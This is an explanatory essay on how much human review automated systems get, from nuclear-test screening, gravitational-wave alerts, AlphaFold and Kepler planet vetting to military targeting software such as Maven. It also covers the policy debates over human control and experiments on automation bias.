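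NET-VISA has not replaced GA. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, which uses data up to the end of 2024, Ali and Alamneh still list NET-VISA among the tools that analysts use to search for missed events. They estimate that these searches supply about 17% of the REB, and they recommend building NET-VISA into the automatic processing.

### Who decides that an event was a nuclear test

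After analysts review the events, software sorts them by whether they look natural. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham estimate from 25 years of statistics that the software sets aside 32% as consistent with earthquakes or other non-nuclear causes. It does not consider 35%, because they are below magnitude 3.5, and it lacks enough data on another 19%. It could not set aside the remaining 14%, but this does not show that they were explosions.

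The Data Centre's analysts use the recordings to estimate an event's place, time and size, but they do not announce whether a country has tested a bomb. That decision has political consequences, and the treaty leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states (CTBTO, 2023). A state can ask the Data Centre to apply the state's own screening criteria or help identify an event's source, but the result counts as the state's product.

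In February 2026, a US official, Christopher Yeaw, alleged that China had carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. On 6 February, CTBTO (2026) said that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) added that stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the system can identify a test. This data alone was not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

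Yeaw was far more certain. He said he had looked at additional data and there was very little possibility of anything but "a singular explosion", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He put it at magnitude 2.75 and argued that China had muffled it by detonating the device in a large underground chamber. China called the claim entirely unfounded. Yeaw may have had evidence that the CTBTO lacked, but the public seismic record is not enough to show whether he is right, and the treaty allows inspection of the site only once it is in force.

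### Gravitational-wave alerts

An astronomer looking for the flash from two colliding neutron stars may have only hours before it fades. The detectors LIGO in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan measure tiny changes in length as a gravitational wave passes through the Earth. Search programs compare the data with the signals expected from various collisions, and also look for bursts of no particular shape. The programs give each candidate a false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce something as convincing. If the rate is low enough, the system prepares an alert with a map of the source's probable position in the sky.

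In the observing run of 2016 and 2017, specialists at each detector and experts on the search programs and data quality had to vet a gravitational-wave candidate before astronomers received any notice of it, according to *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (2019). *Open data from the third observing run* (2023) reports that in the next run, which began in 2019, software sent the first notice within a few minutes of the detection. A rapid-response team then confirmed or retracted it. *GWTC-3* (2021) gives a median of about 30 minutes for the team to vet a candidate and deliver its own alert.

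The team was now closer to being on the loop, but it could not stop the first notice. It could only tell astronomers to ignore the notice, and some might already have turned their telescopes by then. For neutron-star collisions, it is reasonable to risk wasting half an hour of telescope time on a false alarm to avoid starting observations of a real event half an hour late.

The first notices needed checking because many were later withdrawn. Over the whole run, the collaborations retracted 24 of 80 public alerts, according to *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (2022). (*GWTC-3* counts 79 alerts.) The retraction rate rose from about 20% in the first half of the run to about 40% in the second. An astronomer who acted on every first notice would have been wrong at least 30% of the time, and probably more often, because an alert that survived vetting could still turn out to be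 noise when scientists re-analysed the data months later.

The team could correct the software because its members had other information, including data from sensors that monitor the instruments and their surroundings. They could also check, as a seismologist does, whether a signal was missing from a detector that should have recorded it. Most of the alerts retracted in the second half of the run had been reasonably strong in only one detector, although a wave from space passes through all of them. A detector can be badly oriented for a particular source, so a missing signal suggests that an alert is false but does not prove it.

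Two of the 24 retractions came from problems with Virgo's data. In one case, a burst of excess noise led a search program to produce several false candidates in quick succession, until one happened to look convincing enough for an alert. People who knew the state of the instrument could see that the false-alarm rate was misleading during the burst, because it describes a detector behaving normally.

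During the fourth run, which began in 2023, the automatic alerts came to include more interpretation. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (2026) describes two additions. One is an estimate of the chirp mass, a combination of the two objects' masses that determines how quickly the signal rises in frequency. The other is a classifier that gives the chance that one of the objects is lighter than the Sun. Such an object would be remarkable because dying stars are not thought to leave behind black holes that small. These figures help an astronomer decide whether to follow up a candidate before anyone has vetted it, but they assume that the signal is real.

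### Protein-structure predictions

Whoever downloads a protein structure from AlphaFold has to interpret it. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its public database contains more than 200 million predictions, far too many for curators to examine one by one. Each prediction has two kinds of confidence score instead of a reviewer's verdict.

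One score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It is the software's estimate of how closely the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match those in an experimentally determined structure. Most viewing programs colour the model by this score.

| pLDDT | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high confidence, often including the positions of side chains |
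| 70 to 90 | The backbone is probably right, though side chains may not be |
| 50 to 70 | Low confidence, to be treated with caution |
| Below 50 | Very low confidence, often because this stretch has no fixed shape |

pLDDT is a predicted measure of local agreement with the true structure, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the structure is correct. It is also a poor guide to how distant parts of the protein fit together. The predicted aligned error estimates, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), how far off one part would be if another part were lined up perfectly with the true structure. If a protein consists of two rigid lumps joined by a loose thread, both lumps may score above 90, yet the angle between them on the screen may be arbitrary. A biologist who looked only at the colours showing pLDDT could build a theory on a gap between the lumps that does not exist in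 the cell.

A person who reads both scores carefully will still miss some errors. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with maps of electron density from X-ray crystallography, which show where a protein's atoms are. Many matched closely, but others were distorted or had parts in the wrong position or orientation, including some with very high confidence scores. The version they tested also did not account for other molecules attached to the protein, which can change its shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include many such molecules, but the user has to know which ones to add.

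They call the predictions hypotheses because each is specific enough for an experiment to contradict it and was made without measuring that protein. A good hypothesis is enough for someone choosing which part of a protein to study next, but someone designing a drug to fit a pocket a few ångströms wide needs to know that the pocket is there. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, likewise argue that experiments remain necessary.

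Crystallographers use AlphaFold's predictions as one step in working out a protein's structure. Their experiments measure the strength of each X-ray wave scattered by a crystal but not its phase (where its peaks fall), and both are needed to calculate a map of the protein's electron density. A model that resembles the protein can supply approximate phases. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that predictions have worked even where every known structure had failed. The software converts pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, into an estimate of each part's uncertainty, so that doubtful regions count for less. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool that repeatedly rebuilds the model to fit the data and feeds it back to AlphaFold for a better prediction. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* explains that validation software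 then marks problem areas, which a person can fix by hand.

Crystallographers know that if the phases come from the prediction, the map will tend to look like the prediction, even where the prediction is wrong. The map is then not a fully independent check on the prediction. The standard precaution is to leave a small part of the X-ray data out of the fitting and test whether the finished model predicts it.

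### Planets and supernovae without a human vetter

NASA's Kepler space telescope spent nearly four years measuring the brightness of stars, looking for the slight, regular dimming caused by a planet passing in front of one. Pairs of stars that eclipse each other cause similar dips, and so do faults in the instrument. People used to examine the signals and decide which were likely planets, but for the final catalogue a program called the Robovetter made every decision. Out of 34,032 signals, it found 8,054 that resembled a planet or an eclipsing star and accepted 4,034 as planet candidates, according to *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020).

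One reason for the change was the number of signals. Another was that astronomers wanted to know how common planets like the Earth are, so they needed to know how many the vetting missed as well as how many it found. Suppose a catalogue contains 40 genuine planets of some type. If the vetting accepts 80% of real planets, there were 50 to be found, and if it accepts 50%, there were 80. A team of people may accept 80% in one month and 50% in another, or be more lenient with a signal that looks like an Earth. Each decision might be defensible, but nobody could work out how many planets the team had missed.

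Earlier Kepler catalogues treated a signal as "innocent until proven guilty". *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) openly accepts that the Robovetter will reject some real planets, in exchange for applying the same tests to every signal.

Because a program can process simulated data exactly as it processes real data, the Kepler team could measure its errors. They made three kinds of test data:

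- They added artificial planet signals to real measurements. The share that the detection software found, and the share of those that the Robovetter accepted, showed how many real planets the catalogue was likely to miss.
- They turned the measurements upside down, so that a real planet would cause a brightening. Anything that still looked like a planet had to be a false alarm.
- They scrambled the order of the measurements in time, so that a real planet's dips no longer came at regular intervals but the instrument's noise remained.

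The upside-down and scrambled data make it possible to estimate how many false alarms entered the real catalogue. If the Robovetter rejects a share E of the simulated false alarms, and it rejected N signals in the real data as false alarms, then the number that it wrongly accepted is about

$$N \times \frac{1 - E}{E}$$

In the real data, about 26,000 signals did not resemble a planet or an eclipsing star. Suppose, for illustration, that nearly all of those were false alarms and E were 99%. About 260 more false alarms would then have entered the catalogue, making up 6.5% of the candidates. If E were 98%, about 530 would have entered, or 13%. That drop of one percentage point would double the contamination, and nobody would notice it in a team's daily work.

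Simulated signals have limits too. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) reports that for weak signals and long orbits, false alarms and real planets gave overlapping results on many of the Robovetter's tests. The catalogue is least reliable for these signals, which include those from planets like the Earth, with a faint signal and a year-long orbit. The measurements also apply only to the version of the software that produced them. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) found that completeness varied significantly between versions, so each catalogue needs its own correction.

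The Robovetter replaced people in making a uniform list of planet candidates, where a few mistakes do no harm as long as astronomers know roughly how many mistakes it contains. The list doesn't establish whether a particular candidate is a planet, so an astronomer who wants to use a week of telescope time on one would still be wise to look at the data.

Supernova surveys gave up human vetting because there is too much to look at. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, photographs the sky repeatedly and issues an alert for anything that changes. Members of its Bright Transient Survey used to look through promising alerts by eye, a job they call scanning, and choose which objects deserved a spectrum. A spectrum splits the light into its colours and shows whether the object is a supernova, and of what type. *BTSbot* (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes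 a neural network that uses images and 14 other measurements to choose the objects, then requests their spectra automatically. It found 99% of the bright objects, compared with 95% for the human scanners, and was 7.4 hours faster on average.

Out of 1,000 bright objects, people would have missed about 50 and the network about 10. This comparison can only count objects that somebody eventually identified, so it leaves out any that neither the people nor the network recognised. A mistaken request for a spectrum uses some telescope time, but the spectrum usually reveals the mistake. The check is now this better measurement of the object instead of a person's glance at an image.

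The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, makes the old procedure of looking at every alert impossible. Its designers planned for up to about ten million alerts a night. At 20 seconds each, looking at one night's alerts would take about 55,000 hours, or nearly 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The observatory instead sends its alerts to systems called brokers, which classify them and compare them with existing catalogues. Astronomers write filters for the brokers, such as one that selects new, quickly brightening objects near a galaxy, and see only the alerts that pass. If a filter is badly written, an astronomer can miss a whole class of objects without ever deciding to reject one. The alerts stay in an archive, so astronomers can correct the filter and search again, but by then the object may have faded.

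### When a person can be left out

These cases suggest that scientists can reasonably let software make individual decisions without a person when they have measured how often it is wrong and its mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. The Robovetter and BTSbot meet both conditions fairly well. So does the first gravitational-wave notice, which is often wrong but which a team can withdraw within the hour. The CTBTO, which keeps its analysts, has measured its software's errors at least as thoroughly, but they are frequent, and a false accusation of nuclear testing would be hard to take back.

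At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, automated systems discard the data from most collisions before a person sees it. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and the detectors record more than any computer could store. In the two largest experiments, electronics have a few microseconds to accept or reject each crossing, and they pass on about 100,000 potentially interesting ones a second. A large cluster of computers then examines those more closely and keeps at most a few thousand a second. The detector's short-term memory overwrites the rest, so nobody can go back to check a rejected collision.

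Physicists measure the trigger's errors by recording a small random sample of crossings, regardless of whether the trigger selects them. They also use well-understood particles such as the Z boson, which sometimes decays into two muons, heavier relatives of the electron. If one muon was enough to set off the trigger, physicists can check whether the other would have set it off alone, and so learn how often the trigger misses muons of that kind. Missing some Z bosons does little harm, because the collider makes many more and physicists can correct the total, as astronomers do with Kepler's planets. The trigger's errors are therefore acceptable for particles that physicists already know how to look for, even though each rejection is permanent.

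Checks on a collider's trigger are unreliable for particles that nobody has thought of. If an unknown particle travels half a metre before it decays, a trigger that looks for tracks starting at the collision point might reject every example. Simulations would not reveal the error unless someone had already imagined such a particle, and the random sample of collisions is so small that it is unlikely to contain one. The loss could be serious, since finding new particles is one of the main reasons for building the collider.

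By the rule, a person should review at least the strange collisions, but the trigger runs without people because the only alternative is to record almost nothing. Physicists can add a pattern to the list the trigger accepts, as some have done for particles that decay late, and run the collider again. However, they cannot apply the new pattern to collisions the trigger has already discarded.

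## How military systems pass detections and target suggestions to people

Armed forces, like collider physicists, collect more data than people can examine. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his command often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Software now searches much of this material for possible targets. Several people usually review the results before anyone fires a weapon, and the later reviewers tend to see less of the original evidence.

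### From an image to a strike

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, describes the six steps of targeting in the 2013 edition of US doctrine. A commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and match them with weapons, the commander decides, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. The armed forces have revised the doctrine since, most recently in April 2026, and the current edition is not public. The cycle can take weeks for a planned target such as a weapons factory. When a target turns up unexpectedly, such as a missile launcher on a road, staff go through a shortened version and may have only minutes.

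Armed forces differ in how much of this work they automate, but a heavily automated version looks roughly like this:

| Step | What software does | What a person sees and does |
|---|---|---|
| Image detection | Draws a box around a possible launcher and gives it a score | An image analyst watches the video and accepts, relabels or rejects the box |
| Fusion with other intelligence | Links the detection to radar tracks, intercepted calls and earlier reports | An intelligence analyst sees one symbol on a map and can open the reports behind it |
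| Nomination | Ranks possible targets and fills in part of a file on each | A targeting officer sees a list and proposes some of the entries for attack |
| Target validation | Retrieves records of the site and compares its position with a list of protected places | Staff decide whether the target is what the records say it is and may lawfully be attacked |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Estimates the area each weapon would damage and suggests which to use | Specialists see the estimate on a map, and a lawyer advises the commander |
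| Approval | Displays the finished file | A commander sees a summary and decides |

The image analyst is in the best position to tell a launcher from a water tank, because she has the video and can wait for the vehicle to turn. If she hesitates before accepting the algorithm's detection, but the next screen shows only the word "launcher", nobody who sees that screen will know that she was unsure.

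Combining sources can correct such a mistake or make it look more certain. Under the revised doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms to corroborate it, according to NDTV, but two reports corroborate each other only if they come from separate evidence. Suppose an alert has a 9% chance of being correct, as in the search of a million images. An intercepted call then mentions a launcher in the area, and such a call is ten times as likely when a launcher is there as when there is none. The probability rises to about 50%. If the same call reaches the system through two reports, and the software treats them as independent, the screen will show about 91%. An analyst who opens both reports may notice that they quote the same call, but the symbol on the map doesn't prompt her to open them.

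Errors can also pass from one program to the next. DiNapoli describes three programs that the US Army tested together in 2020. TITAN gathers and enriches data from various sources, Prometheus recognises threats in that data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches the targets with weapons. If Prometheus labels a water tank as a launcher, FIRESTORM can recommend striking the tank's coordinates with a weapon suited to launchers. An officer who checked only whether the weapon suited a launcher would miss the mistake.

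Target validation is the main opportunity to catch this, because staff need to ask what the object is, whether the information is recent and whether an enemy is still using the site. Software can help by looking for reasons not to attack. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope to see automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Reviewing a false alarm would take a few minutes, so designers can make the checks very sensitive, although they would still miss a clinic that was not on a map.

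Software can make only part of the comparison required for the legal review. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A program can estimate how far a blast would reach, and perhaps how many people are usually in a building at a given hour. But the military advantage of destroying a launcher depends on the commander's plans. Staff can reduce the expected harm by choosing a smaller weapon or waiting for people to leave.

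The commander then sees a summary of this work. Under the revised doctrine, commanders are responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use. However, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

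### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, also puts information from many sources on one map, displays possible targets, and lets staff move a target through nomination and approval to a unit that can strike it. Staff used to copy coordinates from one program into another, but can now pass a target along in a few clicks, which saves time and prevents copying mistakes. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

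The best-known claim about staffing concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system through repeated exercises. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the automation bias study described earlier, reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the corps could do targeting work comparable to that of about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough, because it draws on the experience of people who used the system and because communications and weapons also changed a great deal in those twenty years.

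One of the corps's targeting officers told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The corps lost nothing if he had been spending the other 75 seconds copying coordinates, but if he had been spending them looking at the image, he had become more like the reviewer who approves half the alerts unread. Bloomberg also reported that the corps's soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, and Maven's software about 60%. A careful check helps most when people are better at the task than the software, as they were here, though the software has probably improved since then.

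The largest claim comes from the 2026 war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic. That is about one target every three minutes. Many staff can work at once, and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war, so people could have had more than three minutes to check each one. The figure also does not measure how many targets matched their descriptions in the files.

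British forces have made a similar claim for ASGARD, a prototype they tried out during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. They presented it as reducing the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). All of these figures come from people who built, bought or used the systems. The figures measure how fast an armed force can process targets, and a force could improve every one of them by checking targets less.

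Language models have added written answers to the output of these systems. An officer can ask in ordinary English which air-defence sites have been active this week, and the model can summarise hundreds of reports in reply. It can also draft possible plans. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces in Iran used Maven with Anthropic's model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. In June 2026 Stanley announced that the Pentagon was building a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster, while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

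A summary is harder to check than a box on an image. An analyst can compare a box with the image in seconds, but to check a summary she has to open the reports that the model used. If the model left out a report that families had moved into a barracks, nothing in the summary will lead her to it. Language models can also produce fluent statements that are false. In DiNapoli's example, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets in an area. She controls the wording of her request, but he thinks her control over the result is an illusion if even the developers do not understand how the platform chooses the targets.

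The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery for the US government and took over much of Project Maven in 2023. Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in 2025 that the agency had begun distributing some intelligence products that no human hands had touched. He was referring only to products that follow a fixed template. The officer who receives such a product is its first interpreter, like a biologist who downloads a structure from AlphaFold. The officer needs to know that no analyst has looked at the image, because readers of intelligence reports would normally expect that one had.

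### Weapons that fire within limits set beforehand

Some defensive weapons must fire too quickly for any of these steps. The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) detects projectiles flying towards a base, tracks them and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator normally certifies the target, but a former operator quoted by DiNapoli described this as just pressing a button to authorise the weapon, in a time that "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". The system can also fire with a person only supervising, or with nobody involved.

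People do most of the interpreting before the attack. Engineers use data on past projectiles to define what counts as a threat, and commanders decide where to place the weapon and when to switch it on. DiNapoli cites an argument that the engineers therefore truly make the targeting decision. This seems only partly right, because they decide what to do about a kind of object without knowing what will be flying over the base on a given night.

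The arrangement is easier to defend for C-RAM than for most weapons, because few civilian objects fly like a mortar round and the weapon protects a fixed place. If it fires at the wrong thing, the crew may be too late to prevent the first mistake but can switch it off before a second. Landmines also act within limits people set beforehand, but a mine cannot tell friend from foe and is difficult to recall, as Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, pointed out to Task & Purpose. Prior limits provide real control only if they exclude most of the things the weapon should not attack and someone can still stop it when the limits turn out to be wrong.

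Defensive systems with some autonomy are common. A 2015 count that DiNapoli cites found at least 30 countries using them.

### What the official rules cover

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not define a single appropriate level, which can differ between weapons. The directive also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

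A new edition may replace the directive's current text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether the department met it.

The 2023 directive covers weapons and excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It applies to a drone that finds and attacks a single tank by itself, but not to a program that proposes a thousand buildings as targets, even if a person approves each one in 45 seconds. TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM are also outside the directive, although together they can detect a target, locate it and recommend how to destroy it. DiNapoli argues that no public US policy specifically governs the use of such software to nominate targets, unless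 the software is part of a weapon.

The gap probably arose because the main worry was about machines that fire without a person. The earlier experiments and calculations give reasons to doubt that human judgement is present whenever a person approves a strike, although that is a natural assumption.

International rules on new weapons leave a similar gap. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal to use. Much of the software used to develop targets never gets this review. The United States, which has not joined the protocol, reviews weapons as a matter of policy but does not accept a duty to review new means and methods. The people who plan an attack must still obey the law of armed conflict, but nobody necessarily has to show beforehand that the software will help them do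 so.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no means of checking whether anyone has done the training. Human Rights Watch objects that initiatives of this kind rely on abstract language about responsibility, which can obscure the obligations that states already have.

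The United Nations discussed the wider subject at informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Separate talks there, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern autonomous weapons and lead up to a review conference in November 2026. Many governments and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control", but states have not agreed on what the phrase means. DiNapoli compares definitions from four organisations, three of which require that a person be able to intervene. C-RAM could fail to meet that requirement when it has only seconds to fire. The United States has repeatedly rejected the phrase and prefers to ask whether a machine does what its commanders and operators intend.

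### Where human judgement belongs

Human Rights Watch wants a person to make a deliberate, informed decision whenever armed forces use lethal force. It bases this on the law, which requires someone to judge whether the target is a military one and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the software's inference is unreliable and the operator cannot tell, the operator may be making these judgements from wrong information. Human Rights Watch therefore wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have rules in place, including rules to ensure that systems work at a speed and scale their users can cope with.

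Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues almost the opposite in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks people are least reliable as a last-minute check in the situations where mistakes are most serious. His example is a white van in a combat zone, where intelligence has linked a reported threat to a similar vehicle. A soldier may look at how the van moves, or whether it is near a known threat. Santoro says that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, he says, the decision rests on the intuition of someone who may be tired or frightened. And if the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect one person under pressure to do better.

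He also points out that any rule for vans must trade missed threats against attacks on innocent people. An armed force should set that balance in advance, through its doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't depend on which soldier is on duty. Operators would watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, but they wouldn't decide whether to overrule it on each van.

Part of this argument is convincing. If a commander thinks a mistaken strike is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, a nervous operator should not substitute a different ratio. But deciding how much certainty an attack requires does not establish what is in this particular van. Santoro's case against overriding the system applies to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". An officer who has just heard that aid workers are using white vans has more information. The officer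 can also hold fire and send a drone for a second look. A system could do the same, but only if its designers had provided for this and the system detected that something was unusual.

Failures of the whole system are also hard to notice. If software that normally misidentifies 2 targets in 100 begins to misidentify 5, then 100 strikes will produce, on average, only three more mistakes than usual. Whoever is monitoring the system will know about those mistakes only if someone has found out what each strike hit, and by then the extra mistakes may already have killed people.

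The two sides also disagree about whether time pressure in war is unavoidable or a choice. It is clearly unavoidable when a mortar round is incoming. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot use lack of time as an excuse when it chose a method that leaves too little time for verification. The Iran figures can be used to estimate how much checking a large force could do. Spending an hour on each of 2,000 targets would take 2,000 hours. One person on 12-hour shifts can work 48 hours in four days, so about 42 people could do it in that time. Twenty people, the number in Probasco's account, would have just under half an hour for each target if they did nothing else. Buildings do not usually move, so for many planned targets the time available for checking depends largely on how many people the force assigns and how early they start.

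Moving responsibility to design would be reasonable only if armed forces did the design work well. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 military projects that use AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Still, moving responsibility to design depends on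 monitoring, so it is a serious problem that three officials did not know whether it would happen.

DiNapoli takes a position between the two. He wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a person is in the loop, because the phrase applies equally to someone who understands the system and someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. He considers human control meaningful if people can understand and shape a system's outcomes. They can do this by designing and testing the system, by operating it or by supervising it, and less control at one stage requires more at the others. He therefore does not require a person to assess every strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects its target.

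Design deserves attention whether or not people trust machines. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Better-prepared sailors might have avoided the collision, but replacing the crew would not have fixed the design.

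One of DiNapoli's examples suggests why a person may still matter at the moment of firing. An autonomous drone follows a group of enemy fighters along a crowded street, waits until they turn into a quieter street, and then fires, killing them and several civilians. The attack may well be lawful, because the drone waited and the deaths may not be excessive. But one block further on there would have been no civilians, and a person might have chosen to wait even though the law did not require it. Designers could program the drone to wait for a clear street whenever it can, but they would have to anticipate this and every similar opportunity for restraint. If the example is a good reason for human control, it supports having someone who can delay that particular strike, which is more than DiNapoli's general standard requires.

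Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the process of finding and striking targets. This is clear when the software offers a map and an officer decides what to attack, but much less clear when the software chooses the target and the weapon and the officer has 45 seconds to object.

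A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who may set such limits. Anthropic supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. It insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon said it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not restrict military operations. The dispute led to a legal battle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the June memorandum then required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

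A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Vice President Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must keep the final say, as Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says* reports. But the revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A supplier's contract could have ruled out that use in advance, whereas the Pentagon can change its own policy when it decides the technology is ready.

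## Why people stop checking, and what experiments measure

An officer with 45 seconds to object to a target may be unable to check it, but people also stop checking when they have plenty of time, because checking takes effort and most checks of a good system find nothing wrong. Experiments on how people respond to wrong advice have given very different results. Radiologists did far worse when the software's advice was wrong, while soldiers in the largest military study were more inclined to distrust software than to defer to it.

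### When a check is worth the effort

Whether to check an output depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how much effort the check takes. If p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the cost of an undetected error and c the cost of checking, then a check pays only when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose a check takes an analyst five minutes and catches 90% of errors, and an undetected error takes ten hours to fix. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, each check saves an average of 10.8 minutes of repair work, so it is worth doing. If the developers reduce the error rate to 0.9%, each check saves only 4.9 minutes, slightly less than the five minutes it takes.

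| Outputs that are wrong | Average saving from a five-minute check | Does the analyst check? | Errors left in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 minutes | Yes | 10 |
| 2% | 10.8 minutes | Yes | 2 |
| 0.9% | 4.9 minutes | No | 9 |
| 0.2% | 1.1 minutes | No | 2 |

The improved system makes fewer than half as many errors, but more than four times as many get through because the analyst has stopped checking its outputs. Its error rate would have to fall to 0.2% for its unchecked outputs to be as reliable as the worse system's checked outputs. Yet if the only consequence of an error is ten hours of repair work, the analyst spends less total time on checks and repairs by not checking.

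The same reasoning does not excuse skipping a check before an air strike, because killing the wrong people is so serious a harm that even a small chance of error justifies hours of work. But the person who does the checking rarely suffers the full consequences of an error. Suppose an error takes up ten hours of the organisation's time but only one of the analyst's. Checking then benefits her only if the system is wrong more than about 9% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, she has a reason to skip a check that the organisation wants her to make.

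People do seem to respond to effort in this way. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. The extra work was in making the correction rather than finding the error, so the experiment does not test the formula exactly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify.

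Evidence also suggests that people check less when automation is consistently accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People probably become less careful because they notice that their last fifty checks found nothing, and few of them work out p × d × L before deciding whether to check.

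### Errors that are too rare to notice

An analyst can only estimate how often a system is wrong, which is hard when errors are rare. If 0.9% of outputs are wrong, there is about a 40% chance that her first 100 contain no errors. If she saw no errors, she might reasonably conclude that the system is close to perfect. Once she stops checking, she no longer collects evidence that could change her mind.

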